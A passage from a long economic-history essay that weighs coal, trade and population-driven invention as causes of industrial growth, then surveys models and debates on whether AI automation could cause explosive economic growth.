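The first figure is the area of woodland Britain would have needed to produce the same energy. The second is based on what buyers paid for the coal. Coal was so cheap per unit of energy that people burned far more of it than they would have burned wood, so without coal they would have used less energy rather than plant 35 million acres of trees.

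Much of the dispute over coal is about this difference. Wrigley and the historian Kenneth Pomeranz put coal at the centre of the Industrial Revolution, while the economic historian Joel Mokyr holds that industrialisation did not depend on it. Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, addressed the question using coal rents and the prices of coal and firewood. They found that rent was typically only 7 to 10 per cent of the value of coal at the pithead, so coal in the ground was not very scarce and most of the price covered the cost of digging it up. They also estimated what would have happened without British coal, an exercise that Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* describes as speculative.

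Coal could have been important despite its low rents, since a cheap resource can benefit its users far more than its owners. But anyone arguing that it was important has to show that its benefits were worth much more than people paid for it.

### Coal compared with invention in general

Tepper and Borowiecki compared coal with other causes by calculating how fast the population could have grown in each period without making people poorer. They started with the Malthusian formula g_A/τ and added the effects of coal, better land and more capital per worker.

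They put this maximum at 0.8 per cent a year in the seventeenth century, 2.8 per cent between 1780 and 1800, and 13 per cent between 1830 and 1860. The British population never grew by more than about 1.5 per cent a year. So from the 1780s, productivity grew too fast for population growth to cancel the gains, and living standards could keep rising.

| Contribution (percentage points a year) | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
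|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Falling share of land | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Productivity growth and falling land share combined | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| More capital per worker | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Land freed by coal | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.3 | 13.2 |

On these figures, general productivity improvements mattered most at first, followed after 1830 by the shift away from land-intensive production. Coal's direct contribution was small throughout. But the coal row counts only the additional land that coal made available, using the price-based conversion. Cheap coal also drew energy-intensive industry to the coalfields, and the table counts that effect under the falling share of land.

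The timing also favours a broader explanation than coal. Bouscasse and colleagues find, in the simplest version of their model, that English productivity rose by about a third between 1600 and 1680, long before steam power could have made a difference. They list developments that fit this timing, including cheaper books, wider literacy, growing overseas trade, and secure land rights that gave farmers a reason to improve their land.

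The economic historian Robert Allen has proposed that this early growth helped lead to the later switch to coal. By the eighteenth century, growth had given England high wages and a large coal industry, so it was profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal, including the steam engine. If Allen is right, coal did more to influence the direction of invention than to start growth.

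### Food and land from abroad

Britain also reduced its need for land at home by importing food and raw materials. By the mid-nineteenth century, its net imports of these goods exceeded 15 per cent of GDP, and it paid for them with manufactured goods.

Tepper and Borowiecki calculated that if Britain had consumed the same goods but produced them all itself, land's share of income would have been about 4 percentage points higher in 1795 and 4.5 points higher in 1845. They also drew on a simulation by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, in which farm imports stay at their 1770 level. Land's share fell from 22 per cent in 1760 to 11 per cent in 1841, but in the simulation it falls only to 17 per cent, so additional imports could explain about half of the fall.

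Trade made Britain less dependent on its own land, but in the simulation, income per person in 1841 would have been 8 per cent higher with the restriction. As Britain exported more manufactures, their prices fell relative to the prices of its imports, which in the simulation reduced income by more than specialisation raised it.

Tepper and Borowiecki conclude that trade became a major direct cause of the reduced dependence on land only in the middle of the century, when modern growth was already well under way. Importing food also does not reduce the world's need for land the way replacing firewood with coal does, because the food still has to be grown somewhere.

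Pomeranz gave more weight to overseas land, suggesting it may have contributed more than coal in the first decades of the nineteenth century. Theodoridis, Warde and Kander, in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, tested this by adding up the land needed to produce traded goods. Britain's exports took more land to produce than its imports, except in the early nineteenth century, when the import that took the most land was potash from North America, rather than cotton or timber. They found that coal generally added more than imports did, although any such comparison depends on how many acres a ton of coal represents.

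Colonies still mattered as a source of imports. According to *Development constrained*, a collection of essays on land and industrialisation, most of the land used to produce Britain's overseas imports was in colonies and former colonies.

### Growth took off before land stopped mattering

Korinek's industrial formula leaves out land, but English production took a long time to become nearly independent of it. After a century of industrialisation, land's elasticity was still more than half its earlier level. Growth did not require a further fall. British output per hour rose by 78 per cent between 1820 and 1870, according to figures that Hansen and Prescott take from Angus Maddison.

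A partial fall in τ was enough partly because the long-run Malthusian wage rises with g_A/(τγ). When Bouscasse and colleagues allow for changes in working days, their estimate of τ falls from 0.49 to 0.22 by 1860. Productivity growth of 6 per cent per decade would eventually have quadrupled wages at the old value of τ and raised them about twentyfold at the new one.

England also approached that ceiling more slowly, as the half-life of a shock to population or wages rose from 116 to 241 years. Falling birth rates broke the link between higher incomes and larger families long before England could have reached the new ceiling.

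The elasticities in the table imply that 10 per cent more land in 1860 would have raised output by about 4 per cent once capital had adjusted, if population had stayed the same. In the Malthusian regime, the increase would have been 10 per cent. Land still limited output in 1860, but it was no longer the dominant constraint.

If labour follows the same path as land, growth could speed up while much of production still needs people, so faster growth alone would not show that labour had stopped being a bottleneck. The change need not take a century, as it did in England, because its pace depends on how quickly the substitute for labour improves and how fast people can build it.

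Coal is in one respect a closer parallel to Korinek's machines than his formulas suggest, because it did a job that land had done, just as the machines would do jobs that people do now. But coal replaced land only as a source of energy. People still needed land to grow food, whereas Korinek's third formula assumes that machines can replace labour in everything.

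## Why industrial growth stayed steady instead of accelerating

World population took about 6,000 years to grow from 4 million to 7 million after the last ice age, but it more than doubled between 1950 and 1990. Although growth sped up over the long run, income per person in the leading economies has grown at roughly the same rate for 150 years. One explanation is that growth accelerated while higher output led to more people, and stopped accelerating when it no longer did. If so, machines that do human work could restart the acceleration.

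### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) added one assumption to the Malthusian model, that larger populations invent more. An idea costs the same to invent however many people later use it, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. If everybody has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use every idea.

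Let q stand for the amount that each person adds to productivity growth. Then

g_A = qL

In the Malthusian model, population grows at n = g_A/τ in the long run. Putting the two together gives

n = (q/τ)L

The growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to its size, so growth is superexponential. Suppose a population starts by growing at 0.1 per cent a year. It takes 500 years to double, and by then it is growing at 0.2 per cent a year. The next doubling takes 250 years and the one after that 125. Any number of doublings takes less than 1,000 years in total, so the equation predicts an infinite population after 1,000 years. Total output follows the same path, because income per person does not change.

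In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to 2,000 years of population data. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumed they were joking. The actual population on that date was a little over 8 billion.

For most of history, though, the equation describes the general trend quite well. In Kremer's data from 1 million BC to 1990, annual population growth was about 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The averages in the table come from his population figures.

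| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Average growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 | 0.01 |
| 4000–1000 BC | 7 | 0.07 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1600 | 265 | 0.12 |
| 1600–1800 | 545 | 0.25 |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59 |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 | 0.87 |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 | 1.9 |

Most of the early figures come from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which Guinnane considers largely guesswork for the years before 1500. Kremer argued that any bias in the atlas would work against his model. McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population rose after major inventions and then levelled off, so their guesses would tend to hide a continuous acceleration. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bias, but it does not make the figures more precise.

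Kremer also looked at regions whose people could not borrow ideas from one another. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, and so presumably by original population. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of exactly this order would be 1 in 120.

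But that calculation treats all other differences between the regions as random. A larger landmass probably also has more species suitable for farming, so the Old World might have led even if large populations were no more inventive. The model also predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needed an effect of population on growth more than six times as strong as in his world data. Even then, the model predicted only about a sixth of the density he recorded for the Americas.

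### Fewer children and more schooling

The simple equation assumes that population responds to technology at once, but in a fuller version Kremer let it respond gradually. As progress speeds up, population has to grow faster and faster to cancel the gains in income. Eventually it cannot keep up, and incomes rise. Kremer also assumed, in line with modern evidence, that population growth falls once people are rich enough, so population growth eventually stops accelerating.

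Galor and Weil (2000), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, proposed a reason why birth rates fell. In their model, parents divide their time between working and raising children, and choose how many children to have and how much to educate each one. When technology hardly changes, children can learn what they need by watching their parents, so schooling brings little benefit. Rapid change makes parents' knowledge outdated and the ability to judge new methods valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each one more. Educated children then speed up technical progress, which makes education even more valuable.

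At first, faster progress also made families rich enough to raise more children, and this effect was stronger. Galor and Weil call this period post-Malthusian, because income and population grew together. Population growth accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in Western Europe's output between 1500 and 1820, but only a fifth between 1929 and 1990.

Fertility rates peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. In England, annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Schooling expanded rapidly over roughly the same period. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 5.2 years for those born in the mid-1850s and 9.1 for those born around 1900.

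These trends fit the model but do not show that the demand for education caused the fall in births. Most other explanations give more weight to high income itself or to the rising value of women's time. The cause matters little for the growth argument, because in each case higher output no longer led to more workers. This change, the demographic transition, came later for the world as a whole, where population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s.

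### Why labour set the pace

After the transition, people could still turn extra output into more capital, but not into more workers. Capital cannot sustain growth by itself. Suppose an economy has capital worth 300, output of 100 a year, and an output elasticity of capital, α, of 0.4. People invest 24 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. Investment is then 24 and depreciation is 15, so the capital stock grows by 9, or 3 per cent.

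If the number of workers and their technology stay the same, doubling capital to 600 raises output only to 132. Investment rises to just under 32, barely more than the 30 needed to replace worn-out capital. Growth stops when capital reaches about 657 and output about 137. More workers would raise total output, but not output per person in the long run.

For output per person to keep growing, each worker has to become more productive. The industrial production function can show this if productivity multiplies labour:

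Y = K^α (EL)^(1−α)

One worker now does the work of E workers from some starting year. If E grows by 2 per cent a year, the economy in effect gains 2 per cent more labour per person each year. The growth of this "effective labour" determines how fast capital per person and output per person grow, so they also grow by 2 per cent a year.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, while the best estimates for capital and labour are nearer 0.3. At that lower elasticity, it matters even more that technology raises the productivity of labour. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that growth can stay steady only if technology acts as though it multiplied labour. If technology multiplied only capital, the shortage of workers would increasingly hold back output.

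This explains how Kaldor's regularities fit together. Because capital and effective labour grow at the same rate, neither becomes relatively scarcer. The labour share and the return on capital therefore stay the same, while wages rise with output per person. New technologies need not disturb the pattern. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *The Great Inflection* (2023), a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, that American growth has stayed close to 2 per cent a year for more than a century, even though electricity, the chemical industry and computers transformed production.

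It is much harder to explain why E should grow at a steady rate. Labour may limit research as well as production. Kremer discussed a research equation by the economist Charles Jones in which progress becomes harder as technology advances. In the long run, productivity growth then depends on how fast the population grows, not on how large it is, so a steadily growing population gives steady productivity growth.

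Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, pointed out a difficulty with this theory. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. Research can keep expanding for a time if more people become researchers, but not indefinitely, so the theory implies that the steady growth of the industrial regime should eventually slow down.

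According to recent work, growth may not have been steady. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, found that total factor productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. A one-point rise is 2 per cent growth when productivity is 50 but only 1 per cent when it is 100. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that the annual gain itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If this is right, percentage growth in productivity tends to decline between these increases, and the steady long-run rate is partly an average across them.

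### How AI could restore the feedback

Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could undo the effect of the demographic transition on growth. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. After that, extra output in developed countries made people richer but no longer increased the population. If AI systems and robots could do all human work at lower cost, people could use extra output to build more of these machines, which would produce more ideas. Davidson would then expect growth to accelerate again, as it did before 1880.

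The new feedback could also be much stronger than the old one. In England before industrialisation, a doubling of income raised annual population growth by only about 0.6 percentage points, even on the higher of two estimates. Children also take many years to become workers, while a factory can make machines much faster.

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10 per cent. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time at over 30 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at over a third. These were lower bounds, and elsewhere in the report he put the overall probability at about 30 per cent. Korinek's claim takes AGI as given, so the relevant figure is the chance of over a third that advanced AI would cause explosive growth once it arrived.

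The argument is weaker if growth stopped accelerating for some other reason. If the easiest discoveries had run out, for example, additional researchers, whether people or machines, would do less to speed up growth. Davidson examined this possibility using several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even though ideas were becoming harder to find. But he acknowledged that modern data offer no direct test of the models, because labour has not responded to output in the modern period.

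In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about how much history supports the argument. Besiroglu said that electricity and computers had not accelerated growth because they could not fully substitute for human labour, so the supply of workers still could not grow with output. Clancy accepted that AI might differ in this respect, but noted that economists do not usually attribute earlier accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. Assuming that AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now, Besiroglu gave a 65 per cent chance that growth would be at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more, and Clancy gave 10 to 20 per cent.

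### What the long record can show

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) extrapolates from the historical record, describing world output since 2 million BC as three phases, each with its own constant growth rate. In Hanson's preferred model, each phase blends gradually into the next.

| Phase | Began to dominate | Time for output to double | Doublings due to the phase |
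|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

Each phase is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth phase brought a similar increase, output would double about every two weeks. In another version of the paper, Hanson described a doubling time measured in days. His model fitted the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a simple curve in which growth accelerates continuously.

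The record contains only two transitions between phases, so a good fit to the past does not make this forecast reliable. Hanson added a third comparison by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier phase, but brain size does not measure economic output. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also an extrapolation. It implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, which the world economy was supposed to approach as the transition to industry ended, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000. If the industrial phase had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next phase would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

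Roodman instead fitted a single curve in which growth depends on the size of the world economy:

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

Here s reflects how much people invest and how productive that investment is, and δ is a constant that allows for depreciation. The exponent B determines how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of world output raises the first term by about 46 per cent. The random shocks represent events such as epidemics, which could have delayed or hastened growth.

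Half of the simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047. Since infinite output is physically impossible, Roodman read this result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroyed something it depends on, such as natural resources.

Uncertainty in the early data has surprisingly little effect on that date. It moved to 2050 when Roodman lowered all the figures in line with their estimated uncertainty, cutting the oldest the most, and to 2043 when he raised them in the same way. This is because growth was certainly far slower in the ancient world than today, and a curve of this type turns any such increase into an eventual explosion.

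Better data could still show that a different kind of curve is more accurate. Davidson accepted that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed that the growth rate rose in a single slow step between 1500 and 1900. Kremer's figures are consistent with this, since population grew as fast in the thousand years before AD 1 as between 1000 and 1600. English productivity also fits a step better than a smooth acceleration, because it was flat on average from 1250 to 1600 and then began to rise. But England was a small part of the world economy, and productivity may have followed a different path elsewhere.

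Some of the data also depend on doubtful assumptions. To fill gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His world series therefore shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death raised wages in England.

A more serious problem is that the curve's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7 per cent, more than twice the actual trend. Davidson therefore built a variant in which future growth starts from the current rate. Roodman's model gave a median date of 2043 for growth to pass 30 per cent a year, and the variant gave 2082. The variant's 80 per cent interval ran from 2035 to 2870, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. The long record is good evidence that growth can increase many times over, but it provides little evidence of when that might happen again.

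In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Growth could therefore accelerate even if Kremer was wrong about population and ideas, provided that machines could replace people throughout production.

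## How fast output grows when machines can do all the work

In the industrial economy, extra capital adds less and less to output because the number of workers does not grow with it. Machines that could do everything workers do would remove that limit. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek review, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and output is

Y = qK + BL

where B is the yearly output of one worker and q is the yearly output of one unit of machine capital. (Trammell and Korinek write A for q.) If machines worth $100,000 produce goods worth $50,000 a year, q is 0.5.

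People can consume these goods or turn them into more machines. Suppose they invest a share s of output each year, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out. The capital stock then grows by s(qK + BL) − δK. Once machines produce almost everything, BL hardly matters, and capital and output both grow at the rate

g = sq − δ

When machines can do all the work, capital no longer has diminishing returns. Each additional unit adds as much output as the one before, because new capital includes the robots and computers that supply the labor.

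Under the formula, growth can therefore continue without new technology, but it need not be fast. The table assumes that people invest 25 per cent of output and that 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year.

| Yearly output per unit of machine capital (q) | Long-run growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | none |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 1.4 | 30 |

With q at 0.15, machines wear out faster than their own output can replace them. Part of what people produce also pays for machines, so output levels off at four times what people would produce alone rather than collapsing. With q at 0.33, output grows about 3 per cent a year, close to what industrial economies have achieved with human workers. But labour is no longer the bottleneck. In the long run, 10 per cent more workers would make almost no difference to output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

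Making labour reproducible is not enough for explosive growth. The growth rate depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines and how much of their output people use for that purpose.

### Imperfect substitutes can be enough

Machines could drive growth by themselves even if they were not perfect substitutes for people. In the earlier economy with one unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 2, output per unit of capital falls from 0.43 with 10 units of capital to 0.30 with 100 and 0.255 with 10,000. It never falls below 0.25, which takes the place of q in the long run.

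With an elasticity of one, output per unit of capital has no such minimum. It falls from 0.1 with 100 units of capital to 0.01 with 10,000, so investment eventually only replaces what wears out. The elasticity would therefore have to rise above one, from about 0.3 today.

Growth can still be slow above that threshold. With the same saving and depreciation as before, a minimum of 0.25 supports growth of just over 1 per cent a year.

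### Rising wages can make robots pay

Full automation could also come about without any improvement in robots. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which people already know how to build a robot that can do any job, but the robot costs too much to be worth using. Production needs ordinary equipment as well as labour, and either people or robots can supply the labour:

Y = A × (equipment)^α × (L + θ × robots)^(1−α)

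Both equipment and robots are measured by their cost, and θ is the number of workers that one unit of spending on robots replaces. Companies start building robots once capital per worker exceeds

K/L = (1/θ) × α/(1−α)

Suppose each worker has equipment worth $400,000, produces $133,000 a year and earns $80,000 of it. The remaining $53,000 goes to the owners of the equipment, a return of 13.3 per cent before depreciation, so capital's share of output, α, is 0.4. A robot that does one worker's job saves $80,000 a year in wages. If it costs $600,000, it returns 13.3 per cent, the same as ordinary equipment. If it costs $1.2 million, it returns half as much, so investors build ordinary equipment instead.

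But wages in an industrial economy keep rising while the return on equipment stays roughly constant. If the wage grows 2 per cent a year, it reaches $160,000 after 35 years, and the $1.2 million robot becomes profitable. Hansen and Prescott's factories became profitable because they improved, whereas robots here become profitable because human labor gets more expensive. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build machines that do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make the machines worth building.

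At the break-even point, an extra dollar of capital adds only 13 cents to yearly output (q = 0.13), so growth does not take off immediately. Machines can sustain growth on their own once q reaches 0.2, which takes another 34 years if productivity A grows by 1.2 per cent a year and robots do not improve. Cheaper robots make far more difference, as the next table shows for the same economy.

| Cost of a robot that replaces one worker | q | Long-run growth (% a year) |
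|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 0.13 | none |
| $300,000 | 0.20 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 0.39 | 5 |
| $30,000 | 0.80 | 15 |
| $10,000 | 1.56 | 34 |

A robot that sells for a sixtieth of the break-even price raises q only about twelvefold, because robots need ordinary equipment to work with, and that equipment gets no cheaper in this example.

### How much people would save

Growth is just as sensitive to saving. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh set q at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 per cent, and let households choose how much to save. Under full automation, households respond to the high return by investing 56 per cent of output, and output ends up growing by 18 per cent a year. If households invested only 25 per cent, output would grow by 2.5 per cent a year with the same machines.

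The households follow a standard rule:

g = (q − ρ − δ)/η

Here ρ measures households' impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they become richer. A higher return rewards waiting more, so they consume less now and more later. Korinek and Suh set ρ at 4 per cent and η at 2. With those values and 5 per cent depreciation, growth would be 3 per cent a year for q of 0.15, 12 per cent for 0.33 and about 45 per cent for 1. In each case households would invest a little over half of output.

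Real households may not behave like this. People who expect to be much richer might decide to spend more now. The distribution of income also affects saving, and Trammell and Korinek cite research suggesting that saving could rise or fall. People who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so a shift of income towards capital could raise saving. But if most of the capital belongs to retired people who want to spend it, saving could fall.

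### When machines get better at making machines

In the long run, output grows at a constant rate if q is constant and superexponentially if q rises. For example, if q starts at 1 and increases by 5 per cent a year while people keep investing 25 per cent of output, growth begins at 20 per cent a year and reaches about 45 per cent after 14 years, when q has doubled. In the usual models of household behaviour, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent this acceleration.

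Companies would have good reason to raise q. As long as labour is scarce, they gain most from technology that makes workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek argue that once machines do the work, companies gain most from making machines more productive or cheaper to build. Automated research could speed up these improvements.

Practice may also raise q, because industries tend to find cheaper methods as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 doublings for computer hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and about 3 for the whole economy, although the last relates costs to research spending rather than production. They guessed that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

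Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and each of the first three lasts a year. The next three last six months each, and the three after that three months each. Any number of doublings would take less than six years in total, just as any number took less than 1,000 years in Kremer's population equation. Physical limits would end the process at some point. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they found no trustworthy data on how fast robots become cheaper.

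*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines take over more tasks as data accumulate, and finds a similar dividing line. Growth stays finite if the productivity of capital is fixed. If that productivity rises with output, even weakly, output becomes infinite in finite time. If it instead improves at a steady pace regardless of output, growth keeps accelerating, but output remains finite at every date.

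### How fast machines could reproduce with present methods

It is hard to estimate q for an economy of robots, data centres, power stations and mines that does not exist yet. Latham-Proença (2026) reports having no credible estimate. *Catch-up growth after AI*, his technical note for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), therefore uses the 18 per cent growth rate from Korinek and Suh as a benchmark and also shows results for 10 and 30 per cent. Growth of 18 per cent would require a q of 0.92 if people invested 25 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wore out each year. Korinek and Suh chose their value of q for a scenario, so the benchmark is not evidence of how productive such machines would be.

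Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used industrial data instead. Binder combined the American government's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, with figures on each industry's buildings and equipment and how quickly these wear out. The full analysis, a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*, covers 398 industries.

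Suppose every industry grows at the same rate. Steelmakers need ore, electricity, and new furnaces, both to replace worn-out ones and to expand. Their suppliers have needs of their own. The faster all the industries grow, the more additional equipment they require, and at one rate these requirements use up everything they produce. This rate, called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest the economy can sustain. In the simple model it equals q − δ, because people save everything.

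Binder then replaced the workers with robots and computing power. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost around the clock. The table shows how long physical output takes to double, with each row adding an assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Years to double with equipment used as today | Years to double with plants running day and night |
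|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and all output is reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row corresponds to growth of 26 or 38 per cent a year, without any technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises only from 1.2 years to 2.1. Data for other rich countries give similar results. With free labour and all output reinvested, Germany's economy would double in 1.8 years and France's in one.

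Saving matters more. With 5 per cent depreciation, the second row implies that q is about 0.6. An economy that invested only a quarter of its output would then grow by about 10 per cent a year. This estimate is rough, because it applies a single q to industries that differ widely, but it shows that Binder's faster growth rates require people to invest far more than they do now.

Binder gives two reasons to expect that they would. Today there is little point in building many more factories, because nobody would be there to work in them. And countries or companies that invested less would soon fall behind. If one country reinvested everything and grew at 80 per cent a year, and an equally large rival reinvested half as much, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. This argument is plausible for rival powers, but it is a weaker guide to what voters would choose in a country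 that did not feel threatened.

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1 to 17 per cent of American output, and construction from 5 to 20 per cent. The second post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition to this economy, with consumption never falling below its present level. Even in this optimistic model, the economy would take several years to approach its maximum growth rate. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand. If people invest half of output and new capital takes six months to become productive, utilities take 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again.

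A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another version of the first post, commented that advanced computer chips could be the bottleneck, because such a complex industry takes a long time to expand however much companies spend. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital required, but acknowledged not having studied them in detail. Binder also accepted that growth could be much slower, though probably not for long, if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing power as assumed.

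Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure by rougher methods. They tentatively estimated that self-replicating robots built with current physical technology could double in number in about a year, whereas the world's most recent doubling of robots took six years. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because every such estimate assumes machines that can do each job as well as a person and at a known price. The input-output tables are good evidence of how much steel and machinery a factory needs, but they describe production by human workers, so they don't show how well robots would run it.

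Binder estimated physical output and did not convert it into GDP, which values goods at their prices. If machines made machinery and materials very cheap, these goods would count for less in GDP, which could then grow more slowly than physical output. Measured income per person would therefore not necessarily double each year, even if physical output did.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's case, and Hammond's reply

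Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their arguments needs no technical progress. They treat AI workers and ordinary capital as separate inputs, both of which people can build, and ask how cheap an AI worker must be for output to grow by more than 30 per cent a year. The answer is

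cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

If people save 20 per cent of output, the limit is about $15,000, which is also the estimated cost of matching the human brain's computing power at 2023 prices.

The result depends heavily on how much computing the brain does. If it does ten times as much as assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000, and growth could not pass 30 per cent unless people saved everything. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that little capital wears out. But Erdil and Besiroglu noted that the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, the cost would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

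They also argue that if machines could do research as well, growth could accelerate even if capital had diminishing returns in production, as long as capital's output elasticity was above about 0.68. Their other argument is that automating most tasks within a decade or so could raise output enough to make growth explosive for a time, even if it later slowed down.

Samuel Hammond criticised this whole class of models in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). In the simplest of them, output is proportional to capital, so capital's output elasticity is exactly one. With a slightly lower elasticity, diminishing returns eventually stop growth from capital accumulation, while with a slightly higher one, output accelerates towards infinity. Hammond considers it unwise to base forecasts on a model this fragile.

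The objection is correct about the very long run, but it matters much less over a few decades. Take an economy in which q starts at 1, people invest 25 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. With an elasticity of 0.95 instead of one, the capital stock still multiplies a thousandfold in about 44 years, and is then growing by almost 13 per cent a year. With an elasticity of 0.7, capital growth falls from 20 per cent a year to below 4 after only five doublings. Fast growth can therefore last for decades if the elasticity is close to one, even if it is not exactly one. How close it is depends largely on inputs that machines cannot make, such as land.

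Hammond also expects diminishing returns to AI workers, and compares them to guest workers in Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants has made an additional worker worth very little. The comparison holds if only the number of workers grows. But in a fully automated economy, machines would also build the equipment and buildings the new workers needed.

Hammond also argues that economies of scale in individual businesses need not add up to gains for the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it expands, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and a better way of making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. This point weakens the argument that research would make growth accelerate. It does not affect the calculation for AI workers, which assumes only that doubling all inputs doubles output.

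A more basic question is who would buy all these goods. Hammond argues that if the owners of capital spent their entire income on more machines, production would exceed consumption and profits would collapse, as happened with China's empty cities. People also have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept a related concern, that raising each person's consumption is harder than supplying more people with the same things. But they reply that in most countries, output would have to rise by orders of magnitude before everyone lived as the richest do now.

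Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Growth of 10 per cent a year for two decades would multiply output by less than seven, so existing wants could absorb that much growth. But if output doubled every year, it would increase tenfold in less than three and a half years. Continued growth at that pace would depend on new wants, or on uses with no natural limit, such as an arms race.

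Hammond also doubts that present institutions could survive growth anywhere near 30 per cent a year, which is harder to settle with a model. Migrants from poor countries close more than 40 per cent of the wage gap with Americans almost as soon as they arrive, with the same skills they had at home. Hammond takes this as a sign that technology and institutions explain prosperity better than the accumulation of inputs.

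Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could slow growth but probably wouldn't prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing it would be so large. They point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried and failed to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. But England was trying to keep its technology from competitors, not to limit its use at home, so this is weak evidence about whether governments could restrain AI.

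Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before it slows again, but struggles to imagine growth ever staying at 30 per cent a year. This view is compatible with growth of 10 per cent a year, which would break the industrial pattern if it lasted two decades.

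## How tasks that still need people limit growth

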